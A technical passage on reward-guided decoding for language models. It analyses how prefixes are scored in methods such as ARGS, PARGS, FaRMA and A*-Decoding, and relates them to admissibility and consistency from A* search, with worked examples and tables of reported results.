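The lemma also requires the win rates between prefixes to fit the Bradley–Terry form, which even a fully flexible model cannot guarantee. Suppose that three prefixes each have three equally likely endings, with rewards of 2, 4 and 9 for prefix P, 1, 6 and 8 for Q, and 3, 5 and 7 for R. If people always choose the higher reward, P beats Q in five comparisons out of nine, Q beats R in five out of nine, and R beats P in five out of nine. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. When the win rates don't fit the Bradley–Terry form, training produces scores that only approximate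 them.

When a response with a good opening loses because of a bad ending, the opening inherits the label "loser". *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small dataset in which this does harm. The best response and two poor ones share an opening, G, while a mediocre response has a different opening, H. People prefer the best response to the mediocre one, and the mediocre one to each of the poor ones. G has won one comparison and lost two, so the learned probability that G beats H is 1/3, and H scores higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The decoder therefore favors H, although the best response begins with G.

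Every label in that dataset is correct for its full response. The error comes from scoring an opening by how often it wins, and it can be large, as the two-opening example shows. If people always choose the higher reward and the base model wrote the responses, A beats B only 10% of the time, so A scores 2.2 points lower. At β = 0.5, the value used in Rashid and colleagues' dialogue experiments, a decoder would start with A about once in 80 attempts. Increasing the reward of A's good ending from 1 to 1,000 would raise A's average value but not its score, because a win counts the same however large the margin.

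In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, Rashid (2026) directly tested the inherited label on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. Rashid cut the losing summary of each pair at a quarter or half of its length and had the base model write three new endings. A reward model then compared the completed versions with the winning summary. The winning summary outscored all three completed versions in 62% of cases when the cut was at a quarter, and in 60% when it was at half.

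If the winner and the three new summaries were equally good on average, the winner would come first only 25% of the time. Rashid concludes that the assumption is reasonable on average. But in about two cases out of five, at least one new ending did as well as the winner or better, so the losing label was weak evidence of how good a summary with that opening could be. The winners may also have come first because a better writer finished them, since they came from the preference dataset and the new endings came from the base model. Having the base model write new endings for the winner's opening too would have separated the effect of the opening from the effect of the writer.

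### A ratio of two policies

Even when Lemma 2 holds, PARGS does not sample from the target distribution. Theorem 3 of Rashid and colleagues describes what it samples from. Take all prefixes of length i, treat them as if they were finished, and form the target distribution for them:

πᵢ(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(r(s)/β).

There is one such distribution, or policy, for each length. Now let s be a prefix of i − 1 tokens and v a candidate for the next one. The decoder chooses v with probability

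q(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · exp(r(sv)/β) ∝ πᵢ(sv) / πᵢ₋₁(s).

The second step divides by exp(r(s)/β), which is the same for every v, and uses p(sv) = p(s) · p(v | s).

This ratio is an ordinary conditional probability when πᵢ and πᵢ₋₁ describe the same distribution over finished texts at two different lengths, and multiplying the ratios along a response then recovers that distribution. They do so when exp(r(s)/β) equals the base model's average of exp(r(sv)/β) over the next token v, up to a constant for each length. This condition does not hold in general. The soft value meets it by definition, but training on inherited labels does not enforce it.

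Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep decoding fast, since computing the exact next-token probabilities of a single aligned policy requires a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. They add that no policy in the series is better than the others, because each applies to a different length. That claim is hard to accept, because users read finished responses, which makes the policy for finished responses the better target. The exponential growth rules out exact sums, but a decoder can still use learned estimates, such as the one in Q♯.

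### How the scores perform

Rashid and colleagues tested prefix scores directly in a small experiment with 40 pairs of TL;DR summaries. They cut ten pairs at each of 25%, 50% and 75% of their length and left ten whole. Two people chose the more promising text in each pair. Excluding ties, a full-response reward model's scores matched their choices on 80% of the whole summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut ones, which is no better than guessing. With at most ten pairs per length, a few different choices would change these percentages a lot, and people may also be poor judges of partial summaries.

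The decoding experiments are larger. The table shows the average reward of finished responses, as scored by a full-response reward model separate from the PARGS scorer. The first three columns come from Rashid's thesis and the last two from the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues. UltraFeedback is a collection of general instructions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) retrains the base model by reinforcement learning, while direct preference optimization (DPO) retrains it directly on the preference pairs.

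| Method | TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | HH, Llama 2 7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B | TL;DR, Llama 3.2 1B | HH, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 | – | – |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
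| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – | 2.05 | 1.92 |

Each average covers 100 responses, or 50 in the last column, and most standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3. Rewards cannot be compared across columns.

ARGS beats unsteered sampling in all five columns. Some of that gain may come from choosing greedily, but the gain is large on TL;DR with GPT-2 Large, and ARGS also beat greedy decoding in its original experiments. Trained reward models evidently carry some usable information about prefixes, and training does not produce the all-zero case.

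The fairest test of inherited labels compares ARGS with greedy PARGS, because both choose tokens the same way. The labels add about 0.5 on TL;DR, 0.2 on UltraFeedback and nothing on HH. Sampled PARGS is significantly better than ARGS on TL;DR and, narrowly, on UltraFeedback (p = 0.04), but not on HH (p = 0.46). In the 2025 runs, its lead over ARGS is 0.10 on TL;DR and 0.22 on HH, about the size of the standard errors. Likewise, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS for 73% of the TL;DR summaries, but on HH it preferred PARGS in only 49% of comparisons and ARGS in 40%, with the rest tied.

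Controlled decoding does worse than ARGS in every column, which is surprising given Theorem 1. Its scorer is trained on prefixes and has a well-defined target, the average value, while the scores ARGS uses could in principle be anything. Rashid used the CD-FUDGE variant, which trains on noisy labels. The resulting errors in estimating the average value may have hurt controlled decoding more than the lack of a guarantee hurt ARGS.

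ARGS did worst on translation. With Gemma 2B translating from English to German, greedy decoding without guidance scored 31.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. ARGS scored 29.4 and greedy PARGS scored 33.2. The reported spread is about 3.5 points for each method, so this only hints that full-response scores can do harm.

How PARGS compares with retraining depends on the task. It roughly matched PPO on TL;DR with GPT-2 Large, but did much worse than both PPO and DPO on TL;DR with Llama 3.2. On HH with Llama 2, DPO won 59% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and PARGS won 27%. PARGS easily beat DPO on UltraFeedback, but DPO did worse than the unsteered model there, so it was probably a weak baseline.

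Best-of-10 applies a reward model only to finished responses, the kind of text it was trained to judge. It far outperformed PARGS on HH and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 preferred its responses on both. However, with Llama 2 as the base model, writing ten full responses adds 900% to the computation, compared with 47% for scoring ten candidates per token with a much smaller reward model.

Training on prefixes did not prevent the decline at high weights either. In a separate test on TL;DR with ten candidates per token, where a lower β means a higher weight, the average reward of PARGS rose from about zero at β = 2 to 3.9 at β = 0.5, then dropped to 2.7 at β = 0.4.

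Rashid and colleagues later replaced the inherited labels. Their new method, FaRMA, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss for finished responses and trains the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this rule holds at every step to the end of the text, each prefix gets its best reachable value, the score of the best response it can lead to. Opening G's two poor endings would then no longer lower its score. FaRMA reached rewards of 2.05 on TL;DR with Llama 3.2 and 1.80 on HH with Pythia, compared with 1.56 and 1.63 for PARGS. It also took about five minutes where PARGS took 31, because it scores every possible next token in one call. Exact best reachable values would barely differ between prefixes of ordinary prose, so the higher rewards probably reflect something more useful that the network learned while being trained toward those values.

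## Admissibility, or never undervaluing what a text can become

FaRMA trains its scores toward the best reachable value, but any trained network will get that value somewhat wrong. Best-first search can return to a prefix it set aside, so scoring a bad prefix too high only wastes the time spent extending it. But if a good prefix scores too low, the search may stop before returning to it and miss the best response. A scorer is admissible if it never scores a prefix too low.

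### A\* and the optimistic estimate

The idea comes from A\* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968 as a way to find the cheapest route through a network. A\* keeps a queue of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the route from the start to point n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cheapest way from n to the goal. The estimate, or heuristic, is admissible if h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost. On a road map, straight-line distance is admissible because no road can be shorter. The search ends when a complete route reaches the front of the queue, which may be well after the first complete route turns up.

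A\* does not depend on adding up distances. Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, describe a robot that must choose the path whose narrowest corridor is widest. A\* with an admissible heuristic solves this maximization problem exactly.

For text, let R be the highest reward any response could earn, and treat a response's shortfall, R − r(y), as a cost that falls due at the end marker. Nothing falls due earlier, so g is zero for every prefix. The true remaining cost from prefix s is R − best(s), and the scorer's estimate of it is R − score(s). Requiring the estimate not to exceed the true cost gives

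score(s) ≥ best(s) for every prefix s.

An admissible scorer gives every unfinished text at least its best reachable value. The average value and the soft value never exceed that value, and both fall below it whenever the text's possible completions differ in reward. A scorer that estimates either one perfectly is therefore inadmissible at every such text.

A system can use the formula of A\* without having its guarantee. *SCPRM* (2026), a process reward model for answering questions from a network of linked facts, ranks partial reasoning by the rewards collected so far plus an estimate of future rewards. Using rewards instead of costs reverses A\*'s condition, so the estimate must never be too low. A model trained to predict future reward accurately will err in both directions, so it will sometimes violate this condition.

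### Why the search returns the best completion

Suppose the scorer is admissible and each finished response is scored by its actual reward. Let y\* be a response with the highest reward, r\*.

Until the search stops, the queue contains y\* or one of its prefixes. The queue starts with the empty prefix, and whenever the search removes a prefix of y\* to extend it, it adds the next longer prefix of y\* along with the other extensions. By admissibility, this entry scores at least r\*.

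Suppose the search stops and returns y. Since y was at the front of the queue, r(y) is at least as high as every other score there, including the score of the entry that leads to y\*. So r(y) ≥ r\*, and y is a best response. A limit on the length of responses ensures that the search stops.

The proof assumes that the search puts every possible extension in the queue and never drops one. A decoder that samples five candidate sentences from the base model at each step violates this assumption, so the proof covers only the texts it sampled, and y\* may not be among them.

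### Three scorers for the two openings

In the two-opening example, the best reachable values are 1.0 after A and 0.4 after B. The table shows the rewards that greedy choice and best-first search obtain with three scorers, assuming finished responses always get their true rewards.

| Score of A | Score of B | Admissible? | Greedy choice | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 |
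| 0.3 | 1.2 | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the first scorer, both methods begin with B. Greedy choice can't return to A, so it ends with a response worth 0.4. Best-first search also finds that response, but A is still in the queue with a score of 1.0, so the search extends A and finds the best response.

The second scorer undervalues A, giving it 0.3. Once B's endings enter the queue, the one worth 0.4 is ahead of A, and the search stops at that ending.

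The third scorer undervalues both openings but ranks them correctly. Greedy choice and best-first search both take A and then the good ending, so admissibility is not necessary even for search, although it is sufficient.

Admissibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scorer to guide one-pass decoding correctly. Greedy choice depends only on the order of the scores at each step, and admissibility does not constrain that order. Adding 1 to the exact average values gives 1.1 for A and 1.3 for B, an admissible scorer that still sends the greedy decoder to B. Adding a large enough constant makes any bounded scorer admissible without changing the text a greedy decoder writes.

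### One good path is enough

The proof uses only the scores of y\*'s prefixes. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, showed what follows for a broad family of search methods. In terms of rewards, the search returns a best response if all the prefixes of one best response score at least r\*, regardless of the other prefixes' scores.

Karpas and Domshlak (2012), in *Optimal Search with Inadmissible Heuristics*, named this property global admissibility and used it to speed up automated planning, where a program looks for an optimal sequence of actions to reach a goal. In one example, a package can travel in either of two identical trucks. Once the first truck has the package, moving it to the second would still reach the goal but waste the effort already spent, so a planner can rule out that continuation without losing the optimal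 plan.

Karpas and Domshlak's experiments also show that protecting too few optimal plans can reduce the number of problems solved. On a set of standard planning problems, A\* search with an ordinary admissible heuristic solved 531 within the time limit. Adding deductions that kept the estimates admissible along every optimal plan raised this to 547. A more aggressive version, which protected only one optimal plan per problem, solved 514 and failed on every problem in two of the thirty domains. Karpas and Domshlak explain that it pruned other optimal plans that the search could have found sooner. The same could happen with text when a question has many equally good answers, since a search whose scorer protected only one of them might take a long time to find it.

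Dechter and Pearl also bound the loss when even the best path is undervalued. A response's floor is the lowest value among its own reward and the scores of its prefixes. The search returns a response whose reward is at least as high as the highest floor of any response. As before, some prefix of the response with the highest floor is always in the queue with a score at least as high as that floor, so no finished response with a lower reward can reach the front.

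With the scores 0.3 and 1.2, the good ending of A has a floor of 0.3 and the better ending of B has a floor of 0.4. The search is therefore guaranteed at least 0.4, and it gets exactly that. More generally, if no prefix of a best response scores more than ε below r\*, the search loses at most ε. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) gives a related bound for learned heuristics, in which the expected loss depends on the largest violation of admissibility along the optimal path.

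The bound requires little of the scores when every reward is 0 or 1. If all the prefixes of one correct response score above zero, the search must return a response with a reward above zero, which means a reward of 1. A scorer that estimates the chance of success meets this condition, although it is inadmissible wherever success is uncertain. In theorem proving with a program that checks finished proofs, a poor prefix score therefore slows the search but cannot make it accept a wrong proof in place of a right one.

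A small guaranteed reward removes this protection. In the first example with twenty binary digits, every string that begins with one scores 1/512. Of the strings that begin with zero, one in 1,024 scores 1 and the rest score 0, so the exact average value is half as high after an opening zero. Best-first search extends the opening one to a finished string that scores 1/512, then stops. It could go back to the opening zero but doesn't, because the finished string is ahead of it in the queue. If strings that begin with one scored 0 instead, the same search would find a string that scores 1.

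### Trading reward for speed

An admissible search has to keep working until no unfinished text could possibly beat the answer it has. Dechter and Pearl call this requirement too restrictive, because A\* spends a disproportionate amount of time separating candidates that are almost equally good. Weighted A\* relaxes it by a stated factor. It multiplies the estimate of remaining cost by a weight w greater than 1:

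f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n).

If h is admissible, every point on the lowest-cost route has an f-value of at most w times that route's total cost. By Dechter and Pearl's bound, the search returns a route whose cost is at most w times the minimum. With w = 1.5, that is at most 50% above the minimum. The larger weight favors nearly complete routes over those that have barely started, so the search usually finishes sooner.

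Several variants keep the same kind of guarantee. Dechter and Pearl analyze a variant whose extra weight shrinks as the search gets deeper. *Fast and Loose in Bounded Suboptimal Heuristic Search* lets an inadmissible heuristic guide the search but caps its values so that the factor still holds. *Faster Than Weighted A\** criticizes such methods as very strict, since they never extend a node that could not lead to a solution within the factor, and proposes a more optimistic approach. Conversely, if a heuristic is known to overestimate the remaining cost by at most a factor of two, halving its estimates makes it admissible.

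For text with a reward only at the end, the equivalent of weighted A\* is to divide the scores of unfinished texts by w and leave the scores of finished texts unchanged. If rewards are never negative and the original scores are admissible, the search returns a text with a reward of at least r\*/w, where r\* is the highest achievable reward. Suppose the admissible scores are 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B. With w = 2, they become 0.5 and 0.6. The search extends B first and reaches an ending worth 0.4, but A's score of 0.5 is higher, so the search extends A and finds the ending worth 1.0. With w = 3, A's score falls to 0.33 and the search stops at 0.4, a large loss but still above the guaranteed minimum of one third.

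A guarantee that the search comes within some factor of the best reward requires a reward with a meaningful zero. A reward model trained on pairs of responses doesn't have one, because adding 10 to all its scores would change what "within a factor of two" means without changing any preference. A fixed allowance avoids this problem. If the decoder subtracts ε from every admissible prefix score, the search loses at most ε in reward, regardless of where the zero is.

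Some inadmissible estimates do well without any strict bound. Dechter and Pearl consider a binary tree in which each branch independently costs 0 or 1 at random. In a deep tree, the cheapest path from top to bottom very probably costs close to a fixed amount per level. A natural estimate of the remaining cost is that amount times the number of levels left. This estimate is inadmissible because it is sometimes too high, but as the tree gets deeper, A\* almost always finds a path whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the cheapest.

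This works because the costs are independent, which makes large parts of the tree similar, so a typical value predicts the best one well. Opening A in the small example is the opposite case, because its typical completion is worthless but its best completion is the best of all. Language model text may often be closer to opening A, since one early idea can determine whether an excellent ending is possible.

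### A near-bound from speech recognition

All of these guarantees need some limit on how far the scorer undervalues a good prefix. Speech recognition had a practical way to approximate such a limit. A recognizer searches for the word sequence with the best total score, which combines how well the words match the sound with how probable they are as language.

Mohri, Riley and Sproat (1996) explain in their tutorial, *Algorithms for Speech Recognition and Language Processing*, that using a tight bound as the estimate keeps the search away from bad paths, while a loose one makes A\* no better than Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches in order of cost so far and uses no estimate. To get a tight bound, they suggest, among other options, completely searching a smaller, simpler version of the problem and using the result as the estimate. They also suggest giving up the guarantee and using an average.

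Chelba (2018), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, combined the two. A first pass with a fast trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, reduced the possible transcriptions to a lattice. A lattice is a finite graph in which every path is a candidate transcription and every link carries a word and its scores. A second pass then searched the lattice with a better but slower model that used the grammatical structure of the sentence so far.

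For each prefix, the search needed an estimate of the best score the rest of the sentence could add. The trigram model looks at only the previous two words, so one backward pass through the lattice finds the best remaining trigram score from every point. The slower model might assign the remaining words higher probabilities, so Chelba added a fixed compensation per word. The estimate would be admissible if this compensation were at least as large as the biggest difference between the two models on any word. In practice, Chelba started from the average difference and adjusted it by trial and error. Chelba also limited the length of the queue, to 40 entries in the experiments on telephone conversations.

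Chelba measured how often this search failed on 2,427 sentences from those conversations. For each sentence, the trigram model supplied its 25 best complete transcriptions, and the slower model, combined with a trigram model, rescored them. For 329 sentences (about 14%), one of the 25 scored higher than the transcription A\* had returned. The true number of failures may be larger, since a better transcription could lie outside the 25.

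In 296 of the failures, a prefix of the better transcription was still in the queue when the search stopped, with a score that was too low, as A's was at 0.3. In the other 33, the limit on the queue had forced the better transcription out. Undervaluing therefore caused nine in ten of the known failures, even though the estimate came from a complete search of a closely related problem.

The failures did little damage to the transcriptions. A\* got 40.5% of the words wrong, compared with 41.2% for the trigram model alone. Choosing among the 25 complete transcriptions gave 40.4%, even though Chelba had tuned the A\* search's settings on the same test data. In this case, scoring a modest number of finished texts worked as well as a search designed to come close to an exact optimum.

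### Why bounds for text are rare

A language model's output lacks the features that made the lattice manageable. The number of possible texts is vast, different prefixes do not merge again at shared points, and no short-memory model estimates the reward closely. The usual substitute is a trained scorer, but ordinary training does not make its score a bound. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) reports that neural heuristics for puzzles overestimate the remaining cost in a significant share of states. Its remedy is to train the network to underestimate and then check it on validation data, which supports admissibility on similar states without proving it for all of them.

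Violations can become very rare on a well-understood puzzle. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** introduces a training loss that directly penalizes inadmissible estimates. In experiments using tables of exact costs for simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube, the loss reduced the proportion of states with inadmissible estimates to less than one in a million. Such a result depends on having exact costs to train on and compare with.

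Admissibility can be proved for formal problems. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a large language model writes a heuristic for a planning domain, along with a proof that the heuristic is admissible. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that checks every step, and further proofs that apply to all domains show that an admissible heuristic leads to optimal plans. This is possible because a planning domain has a complete formal description of its actions and goals. Nobody has an equivalent description of what makes an essay or a piece of advice good, so we can't state a claim about its best completion precisely enough to prove it.

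Sampling completions can show that a scorer is inadmissible, but it cannot prove that a scorer is admissible unless the samples cover every possible completion. Suppose the base model writes a hundred completions of a prefix and the best earns 0.7. The best reachable value is then at least 0.7, so a prefix score of 0.6 is too low. A score of 0.8 might also be too low, since the next completion could earn 0.9.

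If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a score of 1 for every prefix is admissible. But unless some response earns the full reward of 1, the search must then extend every prefix before it can return anything. With ten candidate sentences at each of ten steps, that means extending more than a billion unfinished texts.

The twenty-digit strings show how much extra searching a loose bound can cause even when a perfect response exists. Best-first search finds a string worth 1 after 20 extensions if it scores each unfinished string by the exact best value reachable from it and breaks ties in favor of the longer text. Exact average values plus 1 are also admissible scores, but they put every unfinished string that begins with the digit 1 slightly above 1, so the search has to extend all 524,287 of them before it can return a string worth 1.

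Even a nearly perfect bound may not be tight enough. Karpas and Domshlak note, citing earlier work, that admissible search can have to examine an exponential number of states even when the heuristic is almost exact. This is likely with ordinary prose, because the best value reachable from almost every prefix is high and nearly the same, and an admissible scorer has to score each prefix at least that high. Unless the scorer's errors are smaller than the slight differences between those values, the search cannot use its scores to decide which prefixes to skip.

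Optimistic scores also tend to favor short prefixes. A short prefix has more text still to come, so slightly overestimating each remaining word raises its score more. Chelba warned that longer hypotheses could therefore drop out of a queue already full of shorter ones. Similarly, a decoder with a fixed token budget may use all its tokens comparing promising beginnings before it finishes a single response.

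## Consistency of scores from one step to the next

A developer has to know a prefix's best completion to check whether its score is admissible, and nobody knows this for ordinary text. Consistency is easier to check because checking it only requires comparing scores with one another. But researchers use the word for three different conditions, and a scorer can meet one and violate the other two. In heuristic search, consistency limits how fast an estimate can fall along a path. For value functions, it means that the value of a prefix follows from the values one token later by a fixed rule. In SP-PRM, a method for training process reward models, it means that the scorer ranks prefixes in the same order as the full responses they come from.

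### The triangle inequality

Write c(x, y) for the lowest cost of travelling from x to y. An A\* heuristic h, the estimate of the cost still to come, is consistent if every pair of connected points satisfies

h(x) ≤ c(x, y) + h(y).

Consistency is a triangle inequality. The estimated cost of reaching the goal from x can be no more than the cost of getting from x to y plus the estimate from y. Felner, Zahavi and colleagues (2011) note in *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* that it is enough to check neighbouring points. If no single step lowers the estimate h by more than the step's cost, the total f(n) = g(n) + h(n) never falls along a path.

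The inequality saves work when several routes lead to the same point. If it holds, A\* has already found the shortest route to a point when it first extends that point, so it never has to extend it again. Suppose the start leads to b by a step of length 1 and to c by a step of length 3, b leads to c by a step of length 1, and c leads to the goal by a step of length 5. The estimates are 6 at b and 1 at c. Both are admissible, but the inequality fails because the step from b to c has length 1 and lowers the estimate by 5. A\* extends c first, because 3 + 1 is less than 1 + 6, and finds a route to the goal of length 8. It then extends b, finds a shorter route to c, and has to extend c again to find the shortest route to the goal, which has length 7.

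These repeats can grow exponentially. Felner and colleagues describe a family of graphs, devised by Martelli, in which each added point doubles the work. With six points, A\* makes 16 extensions. But they also prove that such growth occurs only when the costs and estimates grow exponentially too. If all costs are whole numbers and the best solution costs at most λ, then A\* extends each point in its search at most 1 + λ times on average. They add that nobody has reported the exponential case in a real application.

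Text avoids the problem altogether, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any prefix. If the shortfall in reward falls due at the end marker, as before, every earlier step costs nothing and the inequality becomes

score(sv) ≤ score(s) for every next token v.

Consistency requires that the score never rise as the text grows. If finished responses also get their true rewards, every prefix scores at least as high as each of its completions, so the scorer is admissible. A developer could therefore establish admissibility by checking scores one step at a time, without searching for the best completion.

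For best-first search, the inequality adds almost nothing beyond that. A rule called pathmax can repair an admissible scorer that violates it, here by capping each extension's score at its parent's. The scorer stays admissible because the parent's score is already an upper bound on the reward of every continuation. But the cap doesn't change which prefixes the search extends, apart from ties. With or without it, the search extends exactly those prefixes that score above the best reward and whose shorter prefixes all do too.

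Felner and colleagues even argue that inconsistent heuristics can help. A planner with several admissible heuristics can pick one at random at each point, which takes no more computation than always using the same one. A high estimate at one point also limits how short the true distance to the goal can be from neighbouring points, so the planner can use it to raise low estimates there and escape regions where a single heuristic is far too low. This greatly reduced the search effort on puzzles such as Rubik's Cube. But much of the gain came from passing estimates backwards as well as forwards, which requires reversible moves.

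### A cost made out of the score

Chatziveroglou (2025), in *A\*-Decoding*, applies the formula of A\* to mathematical reasoning. A process reward model gives each partial solution s a score r(s) between 0 and 1, and the heuristic is h(s) = 1 − r(s). Text has no natural equivalent of distance travelled, so Chatziveroglou defines the cost of a step from s to s′ as the drop in the heuristic:

c(s, s′) = max(0, h(s) − h(s′)).

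A step that raises the PRM's score by 0.2 has a cost of 0.2, and a step that lowers the score has a cost of zero. With these costs, the triangle inequality holds for any PRM scores, even random ones, because the cost of a step is always at least as large as the drop in h.

When the PRM's score rises, h falls and g rises by the same amount, so f stays the same. When the score falls, g stays the same and f rises by the size of the fall. For any partial solution, f therefore equals its value at the start plus the total of all falls in the score so far.

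| PRM scores, step by step | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A\*-Decoding extends the partial solution with the lowest f. It ranks a solution whose score reached 0.9 and slipped to 0.8 below one that never got past 0.5, and it ranks a solution that climbed steadily to 0.95 no higher than one that made no progress. If the search discarded nothing, consistency would guarantee that it returned the sampled solution with the smallest total fall in score. That solution need not be correct, or even have the highest final score. The rule is plausible, since a fall in score may mark the step where an argument went wrong, but its justification has to come from the PRM, not from the theory of A\*.

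The implementation does discard candidates, keeping only the first five states to arrive at each depth, regardless of score. Chatziveroglou compared it with best-of-64 and particle filtering on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Particle filtering repeatedly resamples a set of partial solutions in proportion to their PRM scores. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens per problem in parentheses.

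| Base model | Best-of-64 | Particle filtering | A\*-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.4% (30,800) | 64.0% (38,900) | 64.4% (35,400) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% (35,200) | 77.0% (36,300) | 76.4% (37,600) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.2% (38,600) | 79.8% (31,000) | 83.0% (28,300) |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.4% (33,300) | 87.0% (29,400) | 88.2% (23,000) |

A\*-Decoding is much better than best-of-64 with the small Llama model. With the Qwen models, it is one or two points less accurate but uses about 30% fewer tokens. The ablations suggest that the guarantee has little to do with these results. Raising the limit from five states per depth to ten or twenty lowered accuracy, even though it brings the method closer to a full A\* search. In a test on 100 of the problems, replacing the 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy at every token budget, although the triangle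 inequality holds equally for both.

### Three equations for three values

For value functions, consistency is an equation between a prefix and its one-token extensions. Each of the three values has its own:

average(s) = Σ p(v | s) · average(sv), summed over next tokens v

best(s) = max best(sv), over next tokens v

soft(s) = β · log Σ p(v | s) · exp(soft(sv)/β), summed over next tokens v

At the end marker, each value equals the reward. Working backwards gives exactly one solution to each equation. In the two-opening example, before the first token, the average value is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 and the best reachable value is max(1.0, 0.4) = 1.0. For the soft value at β = 0.1, the mean of the two weights, 2,203.5 and 31.0, is about 1,117, which gives a value of 0.702.

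Of these equations, only the one for the maximum is consistent with the triangle inequality. When a prefix is scored by the highest value among its extensions, no extension can exceed that score. With an average or soft value, at least one extension scores higher than the prefix unless all the extensions are equally good. For example, choosing opening B raises the average value from 0.2 to 0.3. Capping average or soft values to satisfy the triangle inequality would erase the increases that a decoder uses to choose between tokens.

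A developer can test any of the equations at a single prefix by scoring every possible next token, without finishing a response. If the test fails, the scores are not exact values of the intended kind. Passing proves little, because a scorer that gives every text 0.5 also satisfies all three equations. The equations relate the scores of earlier text to the reward at the end, so the scores are no better than that reward.

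When a reward model is trained only on finished responses, adding a constant to the score of every finished response can make a decoder stop early. Any of the three equations also prevents this, because every prefix score then rises by the same constant and the choice between stopping and continuing stays the same.

### Training toward the maximum

Rashid and colleagues built the equation for the maximum into the training of FaRMA. Mero's pathmax rules for search, which Felner and colleagues discuss, include a similar correction: if all the extensions of a point have worse bounds than the point itself, the search adopts the best of theirs. FaRMA's training does this with a loss. For a prefix s, the loss is

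½ · (score(s) − max score(sv))², with the maximum over all next tokens v.

Training alternates between this loss and the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of finished responses. The prefixes come from the preferred responses in the dataset but have no preference labels.

Taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary is practical because FaRMA has the same architecture as a language model and scores all next tokens in one call. For each TL;DR summary, ARGS called the language model about 60 times and the reward model about 597 times. FaRMA called each of them about 53 times. On HH dialogues, a FaRMA scorer half the size of the base model reached an average reward of 1.41 in three minutes. ARGS took 26 minutes to reach the same reward with a full-size scorer.

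CARDS, a stronger competitor, writes a segment at a time and rejects segments that score too low. It got a lower reward than FaRMA on TL;DR (1.73 against 2.05) and a slightly higher one on HH (1.92 against 1.80), but took three to four times as long as FaRMA. Its responses to the same HH prompt also overlapped much more, averaging 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA and 0.29 for the base model.

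A value function should depend on the base model when the decoder is meant to sample from the target distribution, but not when it is meant to find the highest reward. Rashid and colleagues argue that it should never depend on the base model, because the base model is what decoding is meant to improve. But FaRMA's decoder samples, and any sampler that uses best reachable values gives more weight to openings with a rare good ending than the target distribution does.

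They also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. In practice, training applies the equation only to prefixes of preferred responses, and steering can produce other prefixes. Taking the maximum also turns random errors into an upward bias. If ten next tokens are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten scores is about 0.15 too high on average. Training moves the current prefix's score toward that inflated value, and the error then carries back to the score of the prefix one token shorter.

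### Exact scores for a slightly wrong reward

A learned scorer always contains errors, but they do less harm when the scorer is consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues call a scorer consistent if it is the exact value function of some reward, even if not the intended one. They prove that reweighted sampling with such a scorer does not amplify its errors as the text gets longer.

The reason is a cancellation. Let Ŵ(s) be a learned estimate of W(s), the mean of exp(reward/β) over the base model's completions. The sampler chooses token v with probability

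p(v | s) · Ŵ(sv) / Σ p(u | s) · Ŵ(su), summed over next tokens u.

If Ŵ satisfies the averaging equation, the denominator is simply Ŵ(s). Multiply these probabilities along a response y, and each Ŵ in the numerator cancels the denominator of the next step. Only the first and last survive:

probability of y = p(y) · Ŵ(y) / Ŵ(empty prefix).

This is exactly the target distribution for the reward β · log Ŵ(y). The outcome depends only on the reward the scorer implies for finished responses, whatever errors it makes partway through a text.

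Suppose this implied reward is never more than δ away from the true one. Swapping one reward for the other then changes any model's result on the standard objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, by at most δ. The sampler does as well as possible under the implied reward, so under the true reward it falls at most 2δ short of the best possible result, regardless of the response's length. The probabilities of individual responses can still be quite wrong when β is small, by a factor of up to exp(2δ/β), which is about 2.7 for δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

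If the averaging equation fails, each step leaves an uncancelled factor, and small errors can grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a scorer trained by ordinary regression will not necessarily satisfy the equation. Regression fits each prefix's score to observed rewards without forcing neighbouring scores to agree.

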